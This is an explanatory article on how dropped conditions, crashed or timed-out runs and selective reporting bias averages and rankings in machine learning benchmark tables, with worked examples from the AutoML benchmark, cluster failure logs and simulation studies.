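# How dropped experimental conditions and compute failures bias reported machine learning results

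## Conditions, runs and the gaps in a results table

Machine learning researchers judge a method or model mainly by comparing it with its competitors on the same collection of tasks. They put the scores in a table and reduce the table to an average or a ranking. Some planned scores are missing because a program crashed, the computing budget ran out, or someone dropped a model. Losing scores that would have resembled the rest only makes the average less precise, but if the missing scores would have been systematically lower or higher, the average is biased, and measuring the remaining scores more carefully does not correct it.

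Statisticians encountered missing results long before machine learning researchers did, when survey respondents skipped questions, patients left trials early and trial outcomes went unpublished. Most of their vocabulary also applies to a table of model scores, though imperfectly, because a program can fail in a way that means no score exists, even an unobserved one.

### How a comparison is built

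A comparison starts from a list of tasks and a model slate, the set of methods or models being compared. A method is a procedure for learning from data, and a model is a finished system, such as a particular language model. A condition is one planned combination of a method or model, a task and test settings, such as the time limit. A run is one execution of a condition.

Researchers often run the same condition several times with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. A trained language model's benchmark score can also vary by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Even a modest plan with four models, five tasks and three seeds has 20 conditions and requires 60 runs.

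The results table has one row per task and one column per method or model. Each cell holds the score for one condition, usually the mean over its seeds, so a lost run does not always leave an empty cell. The cell may show a mean over two runs while neighbouring cells show means over three, with no visible difference in the table.

Many comparisons take their tasks from a benchmark, a standard test that anyone can run. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy. They trace the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to fund work on concrete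 problems with unseen test data after being disappointed by grand promises about artificial intelligence. Under the rules Hardt (2025) describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, model builders may do anything with the training set and then compete on the test set.

A benchmark score is already an average before it enters the table. For a model *f* and an evaluation set of *N* items, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, Freiesleben and Zezulka define the empirical error as

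error(*f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ loss(*f*(*x*), *y*),

where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is on one item. Gaps can thus open inside a cell as well as between cells, when a model returns nothing for some items and the score covers only the others.

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, held results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it closed, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

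### From a table to one ranking

Recent benchmarks often bundle many tasks, and readers want to know which model came first. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish two ways of getting from the table to an answer. A cardinal benchmark averages the scores. With *n* tasks, and *s*(*i*, *k*) for the score of model *i* on task *k*, the average is

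mean(*i*) = (1/*n*) × Σₖ *s*(*i*, *k*).

An ordinal benchmark throws the scores away and keeps only the order of the models on each task. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of contests that a model wins against a randomly drawn opponent on a randomly drawn task. With *m* models on the slate,

win rate(*i*) = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ (1/*n*) × Σₖ [1 if model *i* ranks above model *j* on task *k*, otherwise 0].

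(The sum over opponents *j* includes the model itself, a contest it never wins. This lowers every win rate a little and leaves the order alone.)

Average score and win rate can rank models differently. Suppose models A, B and C score 90, 78 and 70 on arithmetic, 70, 72 and 66 on translation, and 61, 63 and 59 on short questions. A has the highest average, at 73.7 against 71.0 for B and 65.0 for C, because it beats B by 12 points on arithmetic. But B beats A by two points on each of the other tasks. B therefore has the highest win rate, with five wins in the nine pairwise comparisons to A's four and C's none.

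Both formulas use results from every task, and the win rate also uses results from every model being compared. If a model has empty cells, neither can be calculated for it until someone decides how to handle them.

### Three routes to an empty cell

The example now covers five tasks and four models, with three seeds per condition. The invented table below shows the full plan and its outcome.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
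|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90 | 78 | 70 | left off |
| Translation | 70 | 72 | 66 | left off |
| Short questions | 61 | 63 | 59 | left off |
| Long documents | runs failed | 47 | 44 | left off |
| Code repair | 55 | 50 | not run | left off |

Model A has no score on long documents because all three of its runs ended without producing one. A failed run can come from a crash, exhausted memory, a timeout or a numerical error. If the machines or services running the test caused the failure, rather than the model, it is an infrastructure error. Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, point out that researchers declare a timeout themselves by setting the time limit, unlike a crash.

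Model C has no score on code repair because the money or machine time ran out before it was tested, not because the model failed. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists cost and computational limits among the ordinary reasons why language systems lack scores on whole tasks, along with private systems that outsiders cannot run and in-house data that its owners cannot share.

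The researchers planned to include model D but left it out, so the published table has only three columns. They may have lost access to the model, judged it out of date, or run it and disliked the result. Seven of the 20 planned conditions have no score, but a reader of the published table sees only two gaps among 15 cells. A dropped condition is one that researchers planned or ran but that is absent from the reported results, so all five of model D's conditions are dropped conditions.

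An empty cell in a results table may mean that nobody planned to run that condition, rather than that someone dropped it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 4,493 of the 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. No single team had planned that table. Developers and leaderboard operators each tested what interested them, so popular models on popular benchmarks are heavily over-represented, a pattern Zeng and Papailiopoulos call "structured missingness". Showing that a condition was dropped requires a plan or a record of runs to compare with the published table.

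### What readers know about a gap, and when someone chose it

A disclosed gap is one that the paper reports. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive writing by eighteen AI models, describes its gaps in fair detail. Its table of outputs lacks 232 entries, or 1.15%. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 77 of these, GLM 5.2 for 15 and Muse Spark 1.1 for the other 140. Luna's missing outputs are all from workplace chat, where it should have produced 270, and they include every output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. The benchmark averages the available outputs and does not penalize missing ones. These details let a reader see that Luna is missing 29% of its workplace chat outputs, even though the overall percentage is small.

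If a paper doesn't mention failed runs, readers cannot tell whether every run succeeded, some failed and went unreported, or nobody checked. The same problem arises in questionnaires that ask people to tick each disease they have had. *Concepts in incomplete data*, in Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, explains that a blank box may mean "no" or may mean that the respondent skipped the question, and that the data alone cannot show which. Most of the theory assumes that the analyst at least knows which values are missing, but for model D only the researchers know this.

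When researchers decide to leave out results matters as much as whether they disclose the omission. If they decide in advance to test the most expensive model on a random half of the tasks, the scores can't influence which results are missing. If they test it on every task and then publish half the results, the table may look identical, but the scores may have influenced which half they chose. Gaps caused by a limited budget can be of either kind. A team may run experiments in a fixed order until the money runs out, or it may watch the early scores and stop paying for the model that looks unpromising. Crashes are unplanned, but someone still has to decide whether to repeat the run, and the other results may already be known by then.

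Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish after seeing them. In medicine, *Identification and impact of outcome selection bias in meta-analysis* (2005) defines selective reporting within a study as publishing only some of the variables a trial recorded. The machine learning counterpart is a results table that includes only some of the conditions the researchers ran.

To discourage selective reporting, the Open LLM Leaderboard made results public and unchangeable once a model had entered evaluation. This rule applies only from submission onward, so it can't stop a developer from testing ten variants privately and submitting one.

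### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

How much a missing score distorts an average depends on why it is missing. The standard classification of these reasons goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps and study only the remaining data.

For each cell of the table, *R* = 1 if it holds a score and *R* = 0 if it is empty. *Y*obs is everything on record, including the filled cells and facts such as the size of each task, and *Y*mis is the scores missing from the empty cells. The classification concerns the probability that a cell is empty, given *Y*obs and *Y*mis.

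Scores are missing completely at random if neither matters:

Pr(*R* = 0 | *Y*obs, *Y*mis) = Pr(*R* = 0).

Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates data missing completely at random (MCAR) with a weighing scale whose battery has run out. The natural machine learning equivalent is a machine lost to a power cut, provided that the runs are of similar length and their order is unrelated to the tasks. If some runs take ten hours and others take one, a power cut at a random moment is ten times as likely to interrupt a given long run as a given short one, and long runs may well belong to the harder tasks.

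Scores are missing at random if the probability depends only on what is on record:

Pr(*R* = 0 | *Y*obs, *Y*mis) = Pr(*R* = 0 | *Y*obs).

The name "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a laboratory has an old computing cluster that loses one run in ten and a new one that loses one in a hundred, and sends most of its hard tasks to the old one. Hard tasks will then have far more gaps. But if the log shows which cluster handled each run, and every run on a given cluster is equally likely to be lost, an analyst has the information needed to correct for the difference. The same is true of Van Buuren's weighing scale, which fails more often on a soft surface, if someone has recorded the surface.

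Scores are missing not at random if the probability that a score is missing still depends on the score itself after the analyst has allowed for everything on record. For example, an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, might have a limit of one hour. It stops early if it finds the solution and otherwise keeps trying until time runs out. If two tasks have the same recorded length and run on the same machine, the run heading for a zero is more likely to time out. If the researchers then leave timeouts blank, scores go missing because they are low. Selective reporting can produce this kind of gap directly, since the researcher looks at the score and removes it.

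Suppose a method scores worse on large tasks and is also more likely to run out of memory on them, with the chance of a crash depending only on task size. The scores lost to crashes are missing at random only if the task sizes are recorded. Otherwise they are missing not at random, because low scores are more likely to be missing and nothing in the data explains why. Even recorded sizes are of limited use if every large run crashed, because the method then has no scores on large tasks from which to estimate the missing ones.

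No test on the table can separate the second kind from the third, because the scores that would distinguish them are missing. Researchers have to argue from what they know about how the failures happened, and the causes of crashes and timeouts often give reason to suspect a link with the score.

### Scores nobody computed and scores that do not exist

Rubin's scheme assumes that each empty cell has a true value that was not recorded. Van Buuren gives a counterexample. In a trial that measures quality of life, a living patient who misses an appointment still has a quality of life, but a patient who has died does not, so it makes little sense to estimate a value for them.

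The same distinction applies to failed runs. In *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2025) observe that when a run exhausts its memory or time, it usually has a true score that more computing power would have revealed. That score is unobserved, as are the score of a run lost to a power cut and model C's score on code repair.

Some gaps in a results table appear because a method cannot converge, and a faster machine would not fill them. Many methods search step by step for the setting that fits the data best, but on some datasets no best setting exists. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, fails like this when one variable perfectly separates the yes cases from the no cases. Making the coefficient on that variable larger always improves the fit, so the search never ends and the score on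 that dataset is undefined. Wünsch and colleagues object to calling such a score "missing". In their view, "failure is the result we get", and it belongs among the findings about the method.

Pawel and colleagues accept the distinction between undefined and unobserved scores but doubt that it is always sharp. If a search stops after 1,000 steps without finding a solution, it may have needed 1,200 steps, or there may be no solution. The classification also depends on what counts as the method. A particular program for logistic regression can fail on a dataset for which a best fit exists. The score is then undefined for that program but only unobserved for logistic regression in general.

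How to treat a run that hits a time limit depends on why the limit was set. If researchers set a one-hour limit only to get through hundreds of runs, a user with a single dataset could let the method finish, and the score it would reach is unobserved. If the purpose is to compare what each method can produce within an hour, producing nothing in that time is an observed result.

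## Why crashes and timeouts do not strike at random

When runs crash or time out, many researchers average only the scores that remain. This shifts a method's average by an amount that depends on the share of tasks with no score and on how much the missing scores would have differed from the rest.

### The size of the error

Let *m* be the share of tasks on which a method has no score, *C* the mean of its completed scores, and *M* the mean that its missing scores would have had. The true average over all the tasks weights the two means by their shares:

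true average = (1 − *m*) × *C* + *m* × *M*.

A paper that averages only the completed runs reports *C*. Its error is therefore

*C* − true average = *C* − (1 − *m*) × *C* − *m* × *M* = *m* × (*C* − *M*).

Suppose a method completes 80 of 100 tasks with a mean score of 85, and would have averaged 60 on the other 20. The researchers report 85, but the true average is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80. The error equals the fraction of tasks missing times the difference between the two means, or 0.2 × (85 − 60) = 5 points.

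The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so a bigger benchmark doesn't reduce the bias. If the completed scores have a standard deviation of 15, the mean of 80 of them has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With 8,000 completed tasks out of 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.17 points, but the average is still 5 points too high.

An error of this size can reverse a comparison. A competing method that completes all 100 tasks with an average of 82 looks three points worse than the method above but is really two points better. If both methods lost the same share of tasks, with the same gap between *C* and *M*, the errors would cancel in the comparison, though each average would still be too high.

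A paper that counts its failures tells the reader *m*, but nobody has observed *M*. On a scale from 0 to 100, the method's true average could lie anywhere between 68 and 88. Narrowing that range takes evidence about which tasks fail and why. (Where a failed run has no true score, as when a search can never converge, *M* has no value until someone chooses one, such as zero for producing nothing.)

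### Which tasks fail

Some of that evidence comes from a benchmark of AutoML frameworks, programs that search automatically for a good prediction model for a given dataset. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) compared nine frameworks, some in several configurations, on 71 classification tasks (predicting a category) and 33 regression tasks (predicting a number). The frameworks had a budget of one or four hours on a machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The researchers divided each task's data into ten parts and ran the framework ten times, training on nine parts and testing on the remaining one. Each configuration therefore needed 1,040 runs to cover every task under one time budget.

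Gijsbers and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

- Memory errors, when a framework ran out of memory or crashed while using it.
- Time errors, when a framework overran its budget by more than an hour. The frameworks did not know about this extra hour.
- Data errors, when some property of the dataset, such as very unequal class sizes, stopped the framework.
- Implementation errors, meaning bugs in the framework's own code.

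The paper calls the failure categories "a bit crude", since one could describe any failure as a bug. Memory and time limits were the main causes, except in one framework with many bugs. Failures clustered on datasets with many rows or many columns. They were also far more common in classification than in regression, largely because classification had more tasks and most of the biggest datasets.

Two small datasets, on yeast proteins and white wine, also produced many failures. In each, the rarest class has only five examples, so whenever one fell into the test part, four remained for training. Three frameworks failed only on these runs, probably because they split the training data again into five parts for internal checks, which left one part with no example of the rare class.

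Gijsbers and colleagues conclude from such patterns that "failures do not occur at random". Large or imbalanced datasets may also be harder, and if so, a framework that fails on hard tasks gets a higher average by failing. Gijsbers and colleagues do not claim to have measured how size and imbalance relate to difficulty. A large dataset isn't always hard, since more examples also help a method learn, and *M* could then be close to *C* or even above it.

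Gijsbers and colleagues make the same complaint about a 2019 comparison by Truong and colleagues, which tested frameworks on nearly 300 datasets with a budget of 15 minutes. Truong and colleagues chose that budget so that most tools would return a result on at least 70% of the datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues consider the resulting comparisons uninterpretable, because a framework could look better by returning nothing on the difficult datasets. If 30% of scores are missing, a 10-point gap between completed and missing scores shifts the average by 3 points.

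The time budget also affects which scores go missing. Frameworks that ran under both budgets in 2023 had more memory errors and timeouts under the longer one, perhaps because they built larger models or kept more of them. But they had fewer implementation errors and fewer failures overall. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that some frameworks, when short of time, stopped searching before they had a model that could make predictions.

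Bugs can be just as concentrated. MLJAR, in the mode designed for maximum accuracy, had 284 implementation errors, more than twice as many as the next framework. Three bugs accounted for 256 of them (149, 82 and 25). All three appeared only in this mode, which combines many models into one, and the combining step is the likely cause. Fixing the most common bug might fill 149 gaps in the results. Treating the 284 errors as separate evidence about MLJAR's reliability would count the same few faults many times.

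A time limit can bias results even when no score is missing. Gijsbers and colleagues also tested a tenth program, Naive AutoML, and gave it up to three minutes to try each candidate model. That was often too short for random forests, which combine many decision trees and usually predict well. In many cases only quick, weak models finished, so the program returned a valid but poor score that understated how well it could perform. The researchers traced the problem to their own time setting, left the program out of the main analysis and published its scores in an appendix.

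### What to score a failure

Gijsbers and colleagues gave each failed run the score of a constant predictor so that frameworks could not benefit from failing. A constant predictor ignores the input and always predicts the overall class frequencies in classification or the mean in regression.

They considered less severe substitutes for the missing scores. Using the framework's scores from its other runs on the same task would bring back the original bias, and would be impossible where all ten runs had failed. A random forest seemed a more natural fallback, but training one takes considerable time on large datasets, so giving its score to a framework that hadn't spent that time would reward poor time management. Many crashes were also so complete that the framework could not have switched to a fallback.

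The objection to the constant predictor is that it is too harsh, and Gijsbers and colleagues themselves call it "very penalizing". On one regression task about the activity of chemical compounds, the other frameworks had typical errors between 0.71 and 0.77 with the four-hour budget. MLJAR's high-accuracy mode has no score there, and the constant predictor's error is 1.6, about twice that of the other frameworks. If a substitute score *F* replaces the missing scores, the error in the average becomes *m* × (*F* − *M*). In the earlier example, filling the 20 gaps with 50 would give an average of 78, which is two points too low, whereas ignoring them gave an average five points too high.

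The seriousness of this objection depends on what the average should describe. The penalty is misleading for someone who wants to know how good MLJAR's models would be once its bugs are fixed. But a user who hits those bugs today gets no predictions, so even the constant predictor's score is generous. Gijsbers and colleagues defend the penalty as fairer to the frameworks that finish, and hope it will encourage developers to make their software more robust.

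The researchers made one exception, for AutoGluon, the framework with the best average rank. A new feature made one of its configurations crash on some tasks under the one-hour budget. The developers had since fixed the bug, and the fixed version performed much like another AutoGluon configuration, so the researchers filled the gaps with that configuration's scores. They explained this decision openly and had a good substitute, but they gave MLJAR's three bugs the full penalty. Their treatment of a bug therefore depended partly on when its developers had fixed it.

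The benchmark also lacks complete four-hour classification results for the same AutoGluon configuration because Gijsbers and colleagues ran out of budget, not because of a crash. They state this in the results section. For the same reason, they reused some 2021 results for frameworks that had changed little, and marked each with an asterisk.

### How often jobs fail on computing clusters

Logs from shared computing clusters give a broader picture of how often programs end early. A cluster records each program a user submits, called a job, and how it ended. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers 7,399 jobs logged over ten days at Princeton University. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) examines a Japanese cluster that a single project used to develop a medical language model. The cluster had 800 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing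 in machine learning.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues analysed 4 million jobs on two clusters at Meta in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes six months at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) covers 96,260 jobs at Microsoft.

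| Cluster | Period | Jobs completed | Jobs failed | Other endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | autumn 2024 | 60.7% | 3.2% | 34.2% timed out, 2.0% cancelled |
| SAKURAONE | December 2024 to March 2025 | not given | 16.9% | not given |
| Meta, larger cluster | 2023 to 2024 | 60% | 24% | 10% gave way to more urgent jobs, 0.6% timed out |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | March to August 2023 | not given | about 40% | about 7% cancelled |
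| Microsoft | 2017 | 69.3% | 17.2% | 13.5% cancelled |

These rates count failed jobs, not missing scores. Many jobs fail on the first attempt because of a typing error or a wrong file name, which the researcher corrects before resubmitting the job. At Microsoft, the most common cause of failure was running out of main memory, followed by input files that the program could not read. Most failures also happen early. Failed jobs used only 0.3% of the GPU time on the SAKURAONE cluster and about 10% in Shanghai. The Princeton figures need extra caution because chemists and chemical engineers submitted two-thirds of the jobs, and some users deliberately let jobs reach their time limit. None of the five studies traces failed jobs to published tables, so we cannot tell from them how many failures left a cell empty.

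What the logs do show is that large and long jobs are more exposed. At Meta, hardware faults hit only 0.2% of jobs on the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time. A job on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before such a failure, and a job on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. This is roughly what one would expect if each GPU is equally likely to fail and a single fault stops the whole job. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance that a job runs for *t* hours without one is

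Pr(no failure) = e^(−*t* / average time to failure).

Over 24 hours, this gives the job on 8 GPUs about a 98% chance of running without a hardware fault, and the job on 1,024 GPUs about a 5% chance. Meta's system automatically restarts jobs after a hardware fault, and a job that saves its progress regularly loses only the work since the last save. Without restarts and saved progress, a table comparing small and large training runs would lose mostly the large ones. Tests of finished models usually need few GPUs, so hardware faults are much less likely to interrupt them.

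Larger jobs also failed more often in other studies, though not necessarily for the same reason. Jobs on more than four GPUs failed more often at Microsoft. *OmniPilot* (2026), which presents a tool for choosing how to run language models on shared clusters, reports that launches succeeded 72% of the time on one H100 GPU and 38% on four. It does not treat the drop as a measure of hardware reliability, and larger jobs may be harder to set up correctly.

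Scheduling rules also make long runs less likely to finish. Meta's clusters could interrupt a job for a more urgent one only after it had run for two hours, so shorter jobs were safe from this. Princeton's users had to state in advance how much time a job would need, but only about a fifth of their requests came within a factor of two of the actual running time. Sheinberg and colleagues attribute many of the timeouts to requests that were too short.

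Cancelled jobs are more suspect than failed ones because users often cancel a run after seeing how it is going. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of GPU time on the SAKURAONE cluster and over 60% in Shanghai. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers deliberately set a high maximum length, watch the model's progress, and end the run when the model has stopped improving or the run no longer seems worthwhile. This saves money, and a run that has finished learning can still supply a score. But if researchers leave the unpromising runs out of the results table, the scores of those runs are missing not at random.

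The log also may not show whether the user or the infrastructure caused a failure. Kokolis and colleagues describe a common error in which one GPU times out waiting for another. The network may have failed, or a mistake in the user's program may have left the other GPU stuck loading data. In Shanghai, faulty infrastructure caused some jobs to stall without an error message. Users eventually noticed and cancelled them, so the log recorded cancellations instead of infrastructure errors.

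### How often papers mention failed runs

Readers could allow for some of this if papers reported their failures. Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies to see how often they do. A simulation study generates artificial datasets with a known correct answer and tests how well competing methods recover it. As in a benchmark, the results table has empty cells when a method crashes or fails to converge.

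Of the 482 studies, 111 (23%) mentioned missing results, 92 (19%) reported how often they occurred, and 67 (14%) reported how the researchers handled them. Ten of the 67 stated that they had none. Where Pawel and colleagues could identify the handling, the most common choice was method-wise deletion, which averages each method over only the runs it completed. The error formula applies directly to this practice. Pawel and colleagues found no clear reason for the choice in 65 of 81 such studies.

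The studies came from four journals of statistics and research methods, including *Statistics in Medicine* and *Psychological Methods*, so the percentages don't apply to machine learning papers. Some of the other 77% may have had no failures to report, but fewer than half of the 482 studies had shared the code needed to check.

A well-known rule in medical statistics shows what can follow. Researchers who use logistic regression to predict an outcome such as death have long aimed for at least ten "events per variable", so a model with six variables would need data on at least 60 deaths. The rule, which has had more than 8,000 citations, comes from a 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues that varied the number of events per variable and looked at how well logistic regression performed.

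Runs with fewer events are more likely to have perfect separation, which leaves them with no best fit. Keeping these runs can put enormous, arbitrary numbers into the average, while deleting them leaves only the datasets on which the method happened to work. Either choice distorts the results most when events are fewest, which is the range in which the study had to decide how many events are enough. According to Pawel and colleagues, later work by Steyerberg and colleagues and by van Smeden and colleagues showed that the 1996 findings were driven by how the study handled runs that did not converge.

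## How the rule for handling gaps changes the winner

When a method has no score on some tasks, researchers must choose a rule for handling the gaps before they can calculate its average. They can delete data, fill the gap with a substitute score, run the method again, or switch to another method, as a user would. An invented example by Wünsch and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. Three methods make predictions on four data sets and are scored on accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

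| Method | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | failed | 0.78 |
| Method 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Method 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | failed |

Wünsch and colleagues put question marks in place of the averages for methods 1 and 3. Six common rules replace the question marks as follows.

| Rule | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Order |
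|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method-wise deletion | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Complete-case deletion | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.865 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Fill with 0.50 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.763 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Fill with the method's own mean | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Fill with the other methods' mean on that data set | 0.835 | 0.838 | 0.830 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Fall back on method 2 | 0.833 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 2, 1, 3 |

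Method 2 is the only one that never failed. It comes last under two of the rules and first under the other four.

### Deleting data

Method-wise deletion averages each method over the data sets it completed, so method 3 gets (0.87 + 0.86 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.850. This shows how well a method does when it works, which is useful to someone who already knows that it will work on their data. As a comparison it is unfair to method 2, because methods 1 and 3 each failed on one of the two hard data sets, 3 and 4, and only method 2's average includes both. Method 2 therefore has the lowest average, even though it beats method 3 by 0.863 to 0.850 on the three data sets they both completed, and method 1 by 0.850 to 0.843 on the three it shares with that method.

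Complete-case deletion keeps only data sets 1 and 2, which all three methods completed. Every average now covers the same data, and the result describes how the methods compare where none of them fails. But methods 1 and 3 pay nothing for failing, and half of the benchmark is gone. The loss grows with the number of methods. If each of *k* methods fails on a share *p* of the data sets, independently of the others, the share that remains is

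(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a comparison drops every data set on which any method failed, and each method fails independently on 5% of the data sets, about 60% of the data sets remain with ten methods and about 36% with 20. More remain if the methods tend to fail on the same data sets.

Wünsch and colleagues reject both kinds of deletion. They distinguish a method's unconditional performance, over all the data sets, from its conditional performance, over only those where a given method succeeded. In another invented example, method A averages 0.85 but fails on 20% of the data sets. Method B never fails and averages 0.72 overall, but 0.85 on the data sets that A completes. Method-wise deletion puts A 13 points ahead, although B did equally well wherever both worked. Complete-case deletion produces a tie and so ignores A's failures. Wünsch and colleagues also see no reason why B's score should depend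 on where A fails. Readers want to compare unconditional performance, but A has none because it didn't return a result on every data set.

The results can depend heavily on the rule for handling gaps, as Pawel and colleagues found when they reanalysed a 2019 simulation study by Carter and colleagues. That study compared seven methods of meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Most of the methods try to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Carter and colleagues simulated 432 settings, 1,000 times each. In some settings there was no real effect, so any effect a method detected was a false positive. Researchers usually aim for a false-positive rate of 5%.

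In one of these settings, random-effects meta-analysis, a standard method that makes no correction, returned a result every time. Its false-positive rate was about 2% under method-wise deletion and about 7% under complete-case deletion. The difference came from the failures of other methods. One of them, p-curve, uses only statistically significant studies, and in 77% of the repetitions it had too few to work with. Complete-case deletion kept only the repetitions in which all seven methods succeeded, which meant discarding 79% of them. In the remaining repetitions, chance had produced significant studies although there was no effect, and such repetitions are the most likely to mislead any method. A reader would judge random-effects meta-analysis too cautious under method-wise deletion and too lax under complete-case deletion. Pawel and colleagues consider complete-case deletion unsuitable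 here because the study was meant to advise researchers on realistic data.

Deletion can reorder methods even when failures are rare. Wünsch and colleagues used simulated data to compare five ways of estimating an odds ratio, which measures how strongly an exposure such as smoking is associated with an outcome such as disease. They generated 100,000 data sets of 50 people in each of four scenarios. Three of the five estimators fail when a data set has nobody in one combination of exposure and outcome, such as smokers with the disease. This happened in 0.01% to 12% of the data sets, depending on the scenario. Switching between the two deletion rules moved estimators by up to three places in the ranking and could change the winner. Some ranks differed even when just over 1% of the data sets had an empty combination.

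Woolf's estimator, one of those that can handle empty combinations, shows how so few data sets can affect the ranking. It slightly underestimated the odds ratio on ordinary data sets and greatly overestimated it on the few with an empty combination. The study measured bias, so these opposite errors offset each other when the average included both kinds of data set, and Woolf's estimator ranked first. Accuracies cannot cancel in this way, so a 1% failure rate would usually distort a table of accuracies less.

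### Filling the gap with a number

With a substitute score in each gap, every average covers all four data sets. Filling with 0.50, the accuracy of coin tossing on a balanced yes-or-no question, treats a failure as a set of guesses, much like the constant predictor in the AutoML benchmark. The order of the methods depends on the number chosen. If *F* fills both gaps, the averages are

- method 1: (2.53 + *F*) / 4
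- method 2: 3.35 / 4
- method 3: (2.55 + *F*) / 4

Method 3 overtakes method 2 once *F* exceeds 0.80, and method 1 does so once *F* exceeds 0.82. Method 2 leads when *F* is below 0.80, so setting *F* to chance (0.50) or to the worst possible accuracy (0) gives the same order here. But zero makes the averages of methods 1 and 3 much lower, so the size of method 2's lead would be misleading.

Filling a gap with the method's own mean leaves that mean unchanged, so it gives the same average as method-wise deletion. Filling it with the mean of the other methods on the same data set at least reflects how hard that data set is. Method 1 then gets 0.81 on data set 3, and method 3 gets 0.77 on data set 4. Using this rule means assuming that a method that failed would have done about as well as the methods that succeeded. In a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 data sets, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues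 used this rule for their ranking and method-wise deletion for their average accuracies, so they treated the same failures differently in two summaries.

For some metrics it isn't obvious what a bad score would be. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Wünsch and colleagues tested a naive way of calculating such intervals for a prediction model's performance, and the software returned an error in 300 of 1,000 trials. When they ignored those trials, the intervals contained the true value 54% of the time. Counting every error as a miss lowered the figure to 38%.

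They then found that the program failed to calculate an interval when all 15 of its measurements were identical, which happened because the model, a decision tree, had learned nothing and was guessing every time. A zero-width interval at that common value would have been correct in all 300 trials, and counting it as correct raises the figure to 68%. The naive method is poor by any of these figures, and its competitor's intervals contained the true value in every trial. But the rule for handling errors changed the naive method's score by 30 points, and nobody could have chosen sensibly between the rules without knowing what caused the errors.

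When a method failed to produce an interval, Cairns and Prendergast, whose study Pawel and colleagues reviewed, substituted one covering every possible value. This interval always contains the true value, so each failure improves the method's hit rate but worsens its score on average interval width.

Wünsch and colleagues object to imputation because they regard a failure as a result, not a missing value. They also object to formulas that lower a method's score in proportion to its failures, since any such formula implicitly gives each failure a score. Pawel and colleagues are more open to imputation. They argue that a comparison doesn't always need an unbiased estimate, and that researchers may accept one that avoids overstating the failed method's performance. They suggest giving the failed method the worst score among the methods that succeeded, which is easy to explain but produces averages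 that are hard to interpret.

### Running the method again

If a run fails because it runs out of memory or time, researchers can repeat it with a higher limit. The new score reflects performance without the original limit, so this rule doesn't suit comparing methods on a fixed budget. Pawel and colleagues recommend repeating only the failed runs, because raising the limit for every run would use extra computing mostly on runs that didn't need it. More computing doesn't always help. Wünsch and colleagues warn that allowing a search more steps can turn a failure to converge into a timeout.

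When a method is too slow to run on every data set, Wünsch and colleagues suggest testing it on a random subset. Researchers should draw the subset while planning the study, without regard to how long the method takes on each data set. The other results are then missing completely at random, so the average over the subset is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data sets.

In simulation studies, researchers can also generate new data sets until every method has enough results. This makes the average more precise but does not remove the bias. If a method fails on small samples, the additional results will also come mostly from larger ones.

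### Falling back on another method

A user whose preferred method crashes will usually try another one. Wünsch and colleagues recommend that studies meant to guide users score this whole procedure: run method A, and if it returns nothing, run method B. In their example with methods A and B, B's average on the data sets that defeat A must be (0.72 − 0.8 × 0.85) / 0.2 = 0.20. The procedure therefore scores

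0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72,

exactly the same as B alone. Someone who has B gains nothing, on average, by trying A first, which neither deletion rule reveals.

In the odds ratio study, the order of Woolf's estimator and another called mid-P often changed between scenarios under the deletion rules. When mid-P had a fallback for the data sets it could not handle, the order was the same in every scenario. This was true whether the fallback was a different estimator or the common trick of adding 0.5 to every count.

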